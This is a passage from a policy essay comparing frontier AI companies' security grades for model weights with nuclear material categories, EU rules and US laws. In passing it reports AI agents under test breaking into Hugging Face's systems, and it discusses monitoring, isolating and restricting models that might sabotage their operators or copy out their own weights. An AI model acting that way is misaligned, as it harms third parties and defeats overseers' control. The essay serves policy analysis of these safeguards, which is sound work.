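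A third threshold concerns AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and the recommended measures are mostly for monitoring and restricting the model. The fourth concerns automated research, for which the industry-wide recommendation is again roughly SL4, along with controls that would stop even the chief executive from misusing a model. Anthropic's own plan does not specify a security level. The company promises to complete ambitious research projects on security, keep central logs of all critical development work, and use AI to search those logs for threats.

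Anthropic is open about this difference and says it can't commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own. That openness is useful to a regulator, but only the security in the company's own plan protects its weights from theft.

The recommendation for automated research is that developers should defend against the strongest plausible attackers who aren't bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime, and that those who are bound needn't treat each other as threats. The required security would therefore depend partly on diplomacy. If the most capable states joined such a regime and kept their word, a lower level might be enough.

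#### What counts as dramatic acceleration

A model crosses the automated research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers for no more than five times their cost. A doubling in the speed of AI progress also crosses the threshold, if automation is a plausible cause and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

Doubling the speed means making two years of progress in one, which is a demanding standard. Suppose the compute used for training and the efficiency of training methods both normally grow threefold a year. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows ninefold a year. At double speed, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

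Anthropic revised the definition again in July 2026, so that the threshold is crossed only if the overall pace of progress rises. It would not be crossed if AI tools sped up progress dramatically but other factors slowed it down by as much.

METR estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic, just under double, which helps explain why METR's Ajeya Cotra could think the threshold had already been crossed. Even if Anthropic agreed with her, its policy wouldn't automatically require SL4, because SL4 appears only in the industry-wide recommendation.

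### OpenAI's two grades

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, and AI self-improvement. In each field, OpenAI rates a model High if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and Critical if it creates a new one. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

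All High models need the same security controls, whatever the field. Employees get only the access their jobs require and log in with several forms of identification. Several people must approve changes to critical infrastructure. Staff watch for intrusions around the clock, outside auditors check the controls, and testers try to break in.

These are sensible measures, but OpenAI doesn't specify which attackers they should stop. Most of the measures could appear at several of RAND's levels, depending on how thoroughly a company applied them. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* made a related criticism in 2025. It described the framework as better than its predecessor but not much of a commitment, because the sections on safeguards generally didn't state how much assurance the safeguards had to provide.

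For self-improvement, OpenAI's High grade begins when a model is worth as much to the company as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Security is the only specific safeguard this triggers. OpenAI says that Critical self-improvement will require large investments, and that it needs to have made significant progress on them by the time a model reaches High. High is therefore partly an early warning, which is useful for security measures that take years to build.

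The 2025 framework contains no controls for Critical models. It requires OpenAI to halt development until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

### When Astra's grade changed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI paused many of its research runs and strengthened the isolation of its research systems. A few weeks later, OpenAI had to deal with another model, Astra, which hadn't taken part in the break-in.

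#### The provisional grade

On the night of 6 August, after several days of strong test results, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, the company introduced stronger protection and encryption for the weights of its more capable models, isolated their test environments, and restricted their access to networks and tools. It also paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

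This was close to using a provisional grade, because OpenAI raised its security on incomplete evidence and kept testing. Development that met the new controls could continue.

By 18 August, OpenAI required its strictest security for all work involving Astra or other cyber models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that a significant number of Astra tasks were still paused while engineers moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. The company had also stopped reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run remained on hold.

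Under the stricter rules, OpenAI began monitoring every use of Astra that involved tools. It estimated that monitoring generally increased the computation needed for the monitored work by about 20 percent.

It's hard to say how much of this the grade caused. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) links the pause to both the break-in and Astra's grade, and notes that OpenAI had committed in its framework to pausing at Critical. OpenAI's later account links the pause to the break-in. The protections announced on 7 August are better evidence that a grade can change a company's security, because OpenAI explicitly introduced them in response to the Astra results.

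#### The final grade

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100 percent on a benchmark of known software flaws. Because these flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

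Experts also tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system. It built one attack that took over the computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system. OpenAI's threshold refers to "many" critical systems, so the company still had to judge whether these and its other results met it.

It had restarted the large training run on 28 August, four days before announcing the final grade, and it released Astra on 3 September. The process took 28 days from the first doubt to release.

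| Date in 2026 | Astra's grade | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Critical not ruled out | Strengthened protection and encryption of weights; paused Astra work that didn't meet the new controls |
| 18 August | Critical not ruled out | Required the strictest security for all Astra work; kept its largest training run on hold |
| 28 August | Critical not ruled out | Restarted that run under new security requirements |
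| 1 September | Critical | Announced the grade and judged the safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Critical | Released the model, with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted |

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework. OpenAI had expected to update it before a model reached Critical, but a model may have reached that level first. OpenAI chose the new controls, applied them and judged them sufficient within a month. A nuclear operator that found Category I material in a Category II store couldn't write the Category I rules itself and then approve its own storage. Still, an indefinite halt might have been a bad idea, and OpenAI did delay valuable work.

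The case also shows that protection against thieves is hard to separate from protection against the model itself. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) mentions encryption of checkpoints, which protects stored copies but not the running one. Most of the other measures were meant to stop Astra from acting without permission, though some would also hinder a thief. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes training frontier models without live internet access, in clusters cut off from outside networks. That should make it harder for either a thief or the model to copy the weights out.

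OpenAI has not said which class of attacker the new grade is meant to stop, so nobody outside the company can tell how much it improved the security of the weights. It may have raised security from SL2 to SL3, or by less than a level. Astra's weights had also existed for some time before 7 August, and stronger encryption would not protect any copy stolen before then.

### The same ability, different protection

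The three frameworks define abilities in different words, so the rows in this table match only roughly.

| What the model can do | Google | Anthropic's own plan | Anthropic's advice to the industry | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic skills make known biological or chemical weapons | SL2+ | ASL-3 or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft | High controls |
| Help a skilled team create new biological weapons | No separate threshold | At least ASL-3 | Roughly SL4 | Halt until a Critical standard exists |
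| Give major help with cyber attacks | SL2+ | No threshold | No threshold | High controls |
| Attack many well-defended systems by itself | SL2+ | No threshold | No threshold | Halt until a Critical standard exists |
| Double the speed of AI progress | SL3 | Security research and monitoring; no level | Roughly SL4 | High controls |
| Fully automate AI research | SL4 | Security research and monitoring; no level | Roughly SL4 | Halt until a Critical standard exists |
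| Manipulate people on a large scale | SL2+ | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

The companies differ most over cyber attacks. An ability like Astra's led OpenAI to pause work and apply its strictest security. The same ability would call for SL2+ at Google, which has no higher cyber threshold. Anthropic's table of thresholds doesn't include cyber attacks, but an Anthropic model that good at hacking would probably have ASL-3 protection anyway because of its knowledge of biology. Google says its actual security may often exceed the recommended minimum.

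The companies also disagree about when AI research becomes dangerous. If AI doubled the speed of progress, Anthropic would consider its top threshold crossed and recommend SL4 to the industry, while Google would recommend SL3. Doubling alone would leave OpenAI's model at High, because Critical requires either progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months or an AI researcher better than any human.

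A low or blank entry doesn't prove that a company is careless. Companies may reasonably disagree about whether defenders could cope with a stolen hacking model. But if several companies have equally dangerous models, a thief can target the one with the weakest security, so that company's security largely determines how hard it is to get such a model.

Other companies have described the attackers they want to stop without naming a RAND level. Microsoft's February 2025 framework required security against most cybercrime groups and insiders for models it graded high-risk. In August 2025, xAI aimed to stop a motivated thief who didn't work for a state. Both descriptions are close to RAND's OC3, so they imply something like SL3 for abilities that Google puts at SL2+.

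#### Fixed baselines

The frameworks helpfully compare a dangerous model with a fixed baseline. OpenAI's biology threshold compares the help a model gives with the help available from 2021 tools. The baseline for Google's misuse thresholds is a world without generative AI, and for Anthropic's threshold for new weapons it is a world with only the best models of 2023. As a result, a closed model's capability grade stays the same even if someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model.

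Google and OpenAI then consider other developers' models when they decide on safeguards. Google may recommend less security for a model if it can do nothing meaningfully different from public models with weaker protection. The companies are in effect making the two ratings a regulator would need, one for how dangerous a model is and one for how much its theft would add to the danger from existing models. They don't publish the second rating separately, so outsiders can't easily see when it has lowered a model's security.

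### Is there any point in acting alone?

All three companies argue that the benefit of their precautions depends on what their rivals do. Google considers its recommended security levels effective only if the whole field applies them. Anthropic gives a similar reason for its 2026 rewrite, arguing that if a careful company stopped to improve its safeguards, less careful ones would overtake it and set the pace.

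Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models, and each has a 20 percent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. If one company cuts its own risk to 2 percent, the chance of at least one theft falls only to 60 percent. If all five do so, it falls to 10 percent.

But when only one company has a dangerous ability, cutting its risk from 20 to 2 percent cuts the total risk by the same amount, so security at that company is worth paying for whatever its rivals do.

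The argument is also weaker for security than for pausing, because encrypting checkpoints and vetting staff may set a company back very little, while stopping training would put it further behind every week. SL4 and SL5 would slow research considerably, however, so a company that adopted them alone would lose significant ground to its competitors.

#### Conditional commitments

Anthropic's answer is to promise some actions only under certain conditions. They apply to models that cross its automated research threshold.

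If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control. This commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If competitors also have such models, and Anthropic has strong evidence that all of them can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards, delaying until it can. Separately, if one competitor adopts a clearly better measure at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay development or release.

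Suppose Anthropic and two rivals all have such models, and one rival has poor security. Anthropic's first promise to delay doesn't apply because Anthropic isn't ahead, and its second doesn't apply because the rival with poor security can't make a strong argument. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but that isn't a commitment.

The conditions are also hard to check because companies keep the details of their security secret. Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't know enough to tell whether a condition has been met.

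By contrast, OpenAI's conditions allow it to reduce its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that the reduction doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

#### How standards could fall together

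Critics worry that such clauses make it easy for companies to lower their standards when competitors do. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*, some accused OpenAI in 2025 of already lowering its standards to release models faster, which the company denied.

Google's clause shows how it could happen without anyone breaking a rule. Two companies might both recommend SL3 for a certain ability but accept less if their security matches that of similar models. If both have SL2, each can point to the other and conclude that its own security is adequate, so neither has to reach SL3.

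OpenAI's version is safer, because two companies can't each be more protective than the other. But a company could still reduce its security until it was only slightly better than the worst in the field. If a rival has published its weights, they have no protection against theft, so almost any security would be better. The main limit would then be the requirement not to increase the overall risk, and OpenAI would judge whether it had met that requirement.

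Accepting lower security because a rival is careless is sometimes justified. If the rival's weights are already public, guarding equivalent weights achieves little. It's much harder to justify when the rival's model is merely easier to steal, since it may not have been stolen yet. A careful clause would distinguish between these cases, but neither Google's nor OpenAI's does so clearly.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) suggests that it wouldn't be enough for a company to match its best rival, either. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises responsibility for them.

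The frameworks scored between 8 and 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent. Nearly all the companies failed to set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept, or to specify the model capabilities at which they would stop development.

The review assessed documents, so a company with excellent security and a vague policy would have scored badly. It also came out before the 2026 versions of Google's and Anthropic's frameworks. The missing risk limits still matter for grading weights, because without a limit a company can't show why a capability needs SL3 instead of SL2+, and a critic can't show that it needs SL4.

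Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties, rather than companies alone, to decide which developers have to make a case for their models' safety and whether that case is good enough.

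## Has any law or treaty set a common grade?

Governments share a category table for nuclear material but have no equivalent for model weights. Even for nuclear material, the treaty makes the table binding only during transport between countries. Within its own borders, each state decides how closely to follow it.

### How the nuclear table spread

The IAEA's first recommendations, from 1972, had no legal force, but governments soon used them to judge one another. In a statement the IAEA circulated in 1975, the United States called them a major factor in deciding whether another country protected its material well enough. The 1989 edition of the IAEA's *The Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* says that experts revised the recommendations in 1977 and that this version became the standard reference.

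Governments began negotiating a treaty in Vienna in October 1977. Representatives of 58 states, including the United States, the Soviet Union, India, Pakistan and Israel, took part over the next two years. They worked from the 1977 recommendations and put a version of the table in an annex to the treaty, the IAEA's *The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (1980). It came into force in February 1987.

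Another annex sets out how each category of material must be protected while it is stored during an international journey. Category III material needs an area with controlled access. Category II material needs constant surveillance by guards or electronic devices, and a barrier with few entrances around the area. Category I storage must also admit only people whose trustworthiness has been checked, and its guards must be in close contact with a response force. A government may not allow an export until it has assurances that the material will get this protection on the way, so a country that wants to buy plutonium has to accept the table at least for the journey.

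Supply agreements can turn the IAEA's recommendations, which are not binding by themselves, into a legal duty for the buyer. DFAT reports that all of Australia's agreements to supply uranium require both sides to apply the recommendations to the material, and that the United States and Canada have agreements with similar provisions. Some agreements also provide for checks. Under an arrangement between the United States and India, visitors to certain Indian reprocessing plants can look at the perimeter and entrances, see the central alarm station and complete a confidential joint report.

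States with their own terms had to translate them into the treaty's categories. An American regulation, NRC (1987), lists the categories beside their American equivalents, such as "formula quantity" for Category I. No official translation exists between Google's security levels, Anthropic's ASLs and OpenAI's High and Critical grades.

#### The 2005 amendment

States agreed in July 2005 to extend the treaty to nuclear material in domestic use, storage and transport, and to sabotage of nuclear facilities. The change took effect only in May 2016, according to the IAEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2021), because two-thirds of the parties had to ratify it first.

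In the full text, *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (Canada Treaty Series, 2023), the articles that require protection according to the category table still apply only during international transport. For domestic material, states must follow twelve general principles as far as is "reasonable and practicable". One of these is the graded approach, which should take account of the current threat, the material's nature and attractiveness, and the consequences of theft or sabotage. The treaty therefore commits a state to grade its domestic material, but not to put 2 kg of plutonium in Category I.

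### More than thirty years of the same limits

The main limits did not change between 1977 and 2011. The 1977 column comes from an older version of the NRC's table.

| Limit | 1977 recommendations | 1980 treaty | 1989 recommendations | 2011 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category I starts, plutonium or uranium-233 | 2 kg | 2 kg | 2 kg | 2 kg |
| Category I starts, uranium-235 enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg | 5 kg | 5 kg | 5 kg |
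| Category II starts, uranium-235 enriched to 10–20% | 10 kg | 10 kg | 10 kg | 10 kg |
| Category III starts, uranium-235 enriched to less than 10% | 10 kg | 10 kg | 10 kg | 10 kg |
| Category III starts, plutonium | No figure | Above 15 g | No figure | Above 15 g |

In 1989 the IAEA noted that some member states had asked for a review of the table as soon as possible, and in any case before a conference on the treaty planned for 1992. The later changes were to details. For example, under the 1989 recommendations spent fuel took the category of the fresh fuel it came from, which for most power reactors was Category III, while the treaty put the same spent fuel in Category II. DFAT says the IAEA began its 1993 revision partly to bring the recommendations into line with the treaty.

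The radiation level at which a state may lower the category of highly radioactive material has also stayed at 100 rads (1 gray) per hour since 1977. According to DFAT, the 2011 revision kept that number but added a warning that a state expecting attackers who are willing to die should consider carefully whether to lower the category at all. A warning was probably easier to agree on than a new number, but it makes grading less uniform, because two states that view the terrorist threat differently can now put identical fuel in different categories.

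The IAEA has also kept a related figure despite criticism. Its inspectors use a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a bomb, which is 8 kg for plutonium. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed cutting the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth, according to a study from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center. That would make the plutonium figure about 1 kg, which the category table puts in Category II. The critics may be assuming a more skilled bomb maker than most thieves could find, but the case shows how hard it is to change a number once many governments have built their rules on it.

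### Who assigns the category and who checks it

Each state decides how to categorise its material. In 1989 the IAEA recommended that states consider the material's type, isotopes, physical and chemical form, dilution, radiation and quantity. The table leaves out chemical form and dilution, so DOE's attractiveness levels follow this list more closely than the table does.

Under the amended treaty, the operator of a site is mainly responsible for protecting it. A national regulator licenses and inspects the site and must have effective penalties available. The state should keep this regulator independent of any body that promotes nuclear energy. The IAEA advises states on request but has no power to supervise how they protect their material.

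States have a lot of freedom to depart from the table. They can choose their own category for spent fuel at home, and they may exempt material from the treaty's protection rules if they reasonably decide that it doesn't need them, given its quantity, its attractiveness and the threat. The treaty doesn't cover military material. No international inspector can overrule a state that misuses this freedom, though a supplier may refuse to sell it more uranium. The nuclear system largely stops companies from choosing their own grades but restricts states much less.

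### Europe's Security Goal

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to provide an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, but doesn't define a scale for it. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives the details. The Code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes, but a developer that doesn't sign it still has to meet the Act's requirements another way.

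A company that signs the Code sets a Security Goal, which states the attackers its security should stop. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, the goal must cover insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the right security measures depend on the goal and include protecting unreleased weights and preventing unauthorised access to networks.

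The Code is more specific about insiders. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists four of the Code's requirements. Companies must check the backgrounds of staff and contractors who can, or might be able to, read or change unreleased weights. They must teach people to recognise and report insider threats, run models in isolated environments to make it less likely that a model copies itself out, and check training data for tampering. Independent outsiders must also review the company's security regularly.

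In nuclear terms, the Security Goal is a design basis threat that the company writes for itself. The company has to consider what its models can do, but the Code has no table that matches capabilities to classes of attacker. The phrase "other expected" attackers lets the company make the most expensive decision, which is whom to defend against. One developer might expect a foreign intelligence service to try to steal its weights, while another with an equally dangerous model might plan only for criminals and disgruntled employees.

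#### The draft with a number in it

An earlier draft of the Code came closer to a common minimum. METR used the third draft as the main basis for its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a sample policy for an imaginary developer. The sample requires at least RAND's SL3 for dangerous models and more for those that pose greater risks. It amounts to a small category table:

| What the model can do | Security required before developing it |
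|---|---|
| Carry out cyber attacks as sophisticated as a state's, at no more than the cost of human experts | SL3 |
| Give non-experts significant help with chemical or biological weapons that could kill more than 100 people | SL3 |
| Roughly double the growth of effective compute, or cheaply replace junior AI researchers | SL4 or higher |

Google recommends only SL2+ for its weapons and cyber thresholds, so a rule like METR's sample would have required more. The final Code instead lets each company describe in words the attackers it aims to defend against. A company can still choose a goal equivalent to SL3. This approach avoids tying European rules to an American research organisation's scale, but a regulator can no longer compare two companies by number.

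METR says the sample is not its view of an ideal policy, and acknowledges that nobody had yet developed the security measures for SL4 and above. If a law had contained the third row, a developer approaching that threshold would have had to stop and wait for those measures. Some people would say this pause is the purpose of the rule, but others would call the rule a ban on automated AI research disguised as a security standard.

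#### What the Commission can do

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These are strong powers, but the Commission would have to show that a particular company's security was inadequate for a particular model. Without a table of grades to cite, it has to argue about which attackers a reasonable developer would have expected, possibly using intelligence it can't publish.

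### American laws

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. A framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against theft or tampering, but the law doesn't set a minimum level of security. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act also relies on frameworks that developers write themselves.

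This approach can penalise an ambitious promise. If one developer promises SL2 and achieves it, while another promises SL4 but achieves only SL3, the second developer's weights are better protected, but only that developer has broken its framework. Publication gives some protection against low promises because customers and journalists can see them, but a company can avoid embarrassment by describing its security vaguely.

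#### A graded rule for defence contractors

One American law adopts a graded approach to weights. The annual defence act for 2026 orders the Department of Defense to write a security framework for the AI systems it acquires, including their weights, source code and training data. The US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires security "proportional" to the risk that theft or tampering would pose to national security or foreign policy. This requirement is close to the nuclear definition of the graded approach. A separate section covers the security of AI systems the department itself uses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

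Section 1513 sets a standard for only the top level of security, which covers the highly capable systems that skilled attackers would most want. Protection at that level must be similar to that of US national security systems. The act doesn't specify the number of lower levels or the capabilities that would place a model in the top one. The department must also weigh the benefits of stricter security against how much it would slow AI development, a kind of trade-off that nuclear regulators rarely face when they set security requirements for a vault.

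The section applies to companies that develop, deploy, store or host these systems under a defence contract. It therefore does not cover a laboratory's newest internal model unless the department acquires that model. The rule could still affect much of commercial AI. If a company sells the department the same model it offers to the public, strict protection for the military's copy achieves little while a thief can steal another copy from a commercial data centre. The act lets the department adapt its requirements to each contractor's tasks, so the effect on commercial AI will depend on the detailed rules.

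Those rules may take years. *CMMC For AI?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that the act sets no deadline for the framework and requires only a progress report to Congress by 16 June 2026. The department's existing security certification for contractors, which the new framework is supposed to extend, began with the defence act for 2020 and became final only in autumn 2025. At the same pace, graded rules for weights would arrive around the end of 2031.

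### When the grade is wrong

The nuclear, European and Californian systems treat a mistaken grade differently.

| | Nuclear material | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the grade | The state, which must use the treaty's table for international transport | The developer, by naming the attackers it plans for | The developer, in its own framework |
| Who checks | The national regulator, and sometimes a supplier country | Independent reviewers and the European Commission | The state's attorney general |
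| What happens if protection is too weak | The regulator can impose penalties, and a supplier can stop exports | The Commission can order changes or impose a fine | No penalty for a weak promise, if the developer keeps it |

A grade can be too low because somebody misapplied the rule or because the rule itself is bad. Nuclear regulators are well equipped to find misapplied rules. An inspector who finds 3 kg of plutonium metal in a Category II store can weigh it to show that the operator was wrong. Regulators are much slower to correct bad rules, as the unchanged radiation threshold shows.

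By contrast, an AI company can rewrite a bad threshold within weeks, as OpenAI did with its controls when Astra's test results came in. But outsiders have no agreed rule to check the company's grade against, so a company that chooses too low a level may discover the mistake only after somebody steals the weights, if at all.

### The argument over a fixed public table

A government could end much of this uncertainty by publishing a table that assigns a minimum security level to each dangerous ability. The IAEA's recommendations include a similar table for nuclear material, so Australia can put them into a uranium agreement and know roughly what protection it is asking for. With a table for weights, a data centre could offer storage suitable for a given category, and a government could require the same protection from every developer whose model reached that category.

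A table would also take the decision about how much protection weights need away from the company that has to pay for it, though how far would depend on who ran the tests. If a table said that models giving "substantial help" with a biological weapon needed SL4, and each developer judged for itself what counted as substantial, developers would still be grading themselves. A public table therefore needs outside evaluators with access to models before release, and developers may reasonably worry that giving more people access creates another way for the weights to leak.

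#### Would it go out of date?

The most serious objection is speed, since the treaty amendment took 130 months to come into force. If open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months, as Epoch AI estimated, they could catch up with the best closed model of the day more than 30 times in that period. Non-binding recommendations may not be much faster. The IAEA's list of revisions has two gaps of about twelve years, from 1977 to 1989 and from 1999 to 2011.

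Supporters of a table can reply that abilities go out of date more slowly than the tests for them. The table could list abilities, such as breaking into well-defended networks without help, and a technical body could update the tests every few months. Nuclear rules are already split in a similar way. DFAT describes the treaty as mainly about what to protect, while the IAEA's recommendations cover how to protect it.

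That helps but doesn't remove the problem, because the meaning of "well-defended" will change as defences improve. The technical body would have to decide each year what the term means, and its decisions would matter as much as the table. A fixed table would also need an exemption, like the EU's, for models weaker than the best public one.

Putting the table in a separate document that laws refer to would make it easier to update. But the nuclear experience suggests that the more laws and contracts refer to a document, the more cautious its editors have to be. DFAT warns that any revision of the IAEA's recommendations can affect legal duties in many supply agreements. Partly for that reason, Revision 5 kept detailed instructions that didn't fit the agency's new system of guidance documents.

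Publishing a standard lets people find its mistakes. NRC staff could show that 1 gray per hour was too low because the number was in the regulations. If a company privately assumes that no foreign state will target it, nobody outside the company can challenge the assumption.

#### Would it tell thieves where to look?

Another objection is that a public grade would help thieves choose a target. If a regulator announced that only one company's model was in the top category, a foreign intelligence service would know which weights to steal. Publishing security levels might be worse, because a criminal gang could look for valuable models with only SL2 protection.

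Nuclear regulators deal with this by publishing the table and keeping the details of each site's protection secret. Confidentiality is one of the amended treaty's twelve principles. Anyone can look up the category of 2 kg of plutonium, but not where the alarms are or how many guards are on duty. A table for weights could likewise set public minimum levels without revealing how each company meets them. A thief would learn something from a public minimum, but companies that want to deter attackers could exceed it without saying by how much.

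For released models, a public grade would also reveal little that companies don't already announce. OpenAI said publicly that Astra had reached its Critical threshold, and developers publish benchmark scores to attract customers. The objection is much stronger for models that a company uses only internally, since a thief might not otherwise know that they exist. A regulator could receive those grades in confidence and publish each one when the company releases the model. The regulator's records would then list the most dangerous unreleased models at every company, so they would need strong protection too.
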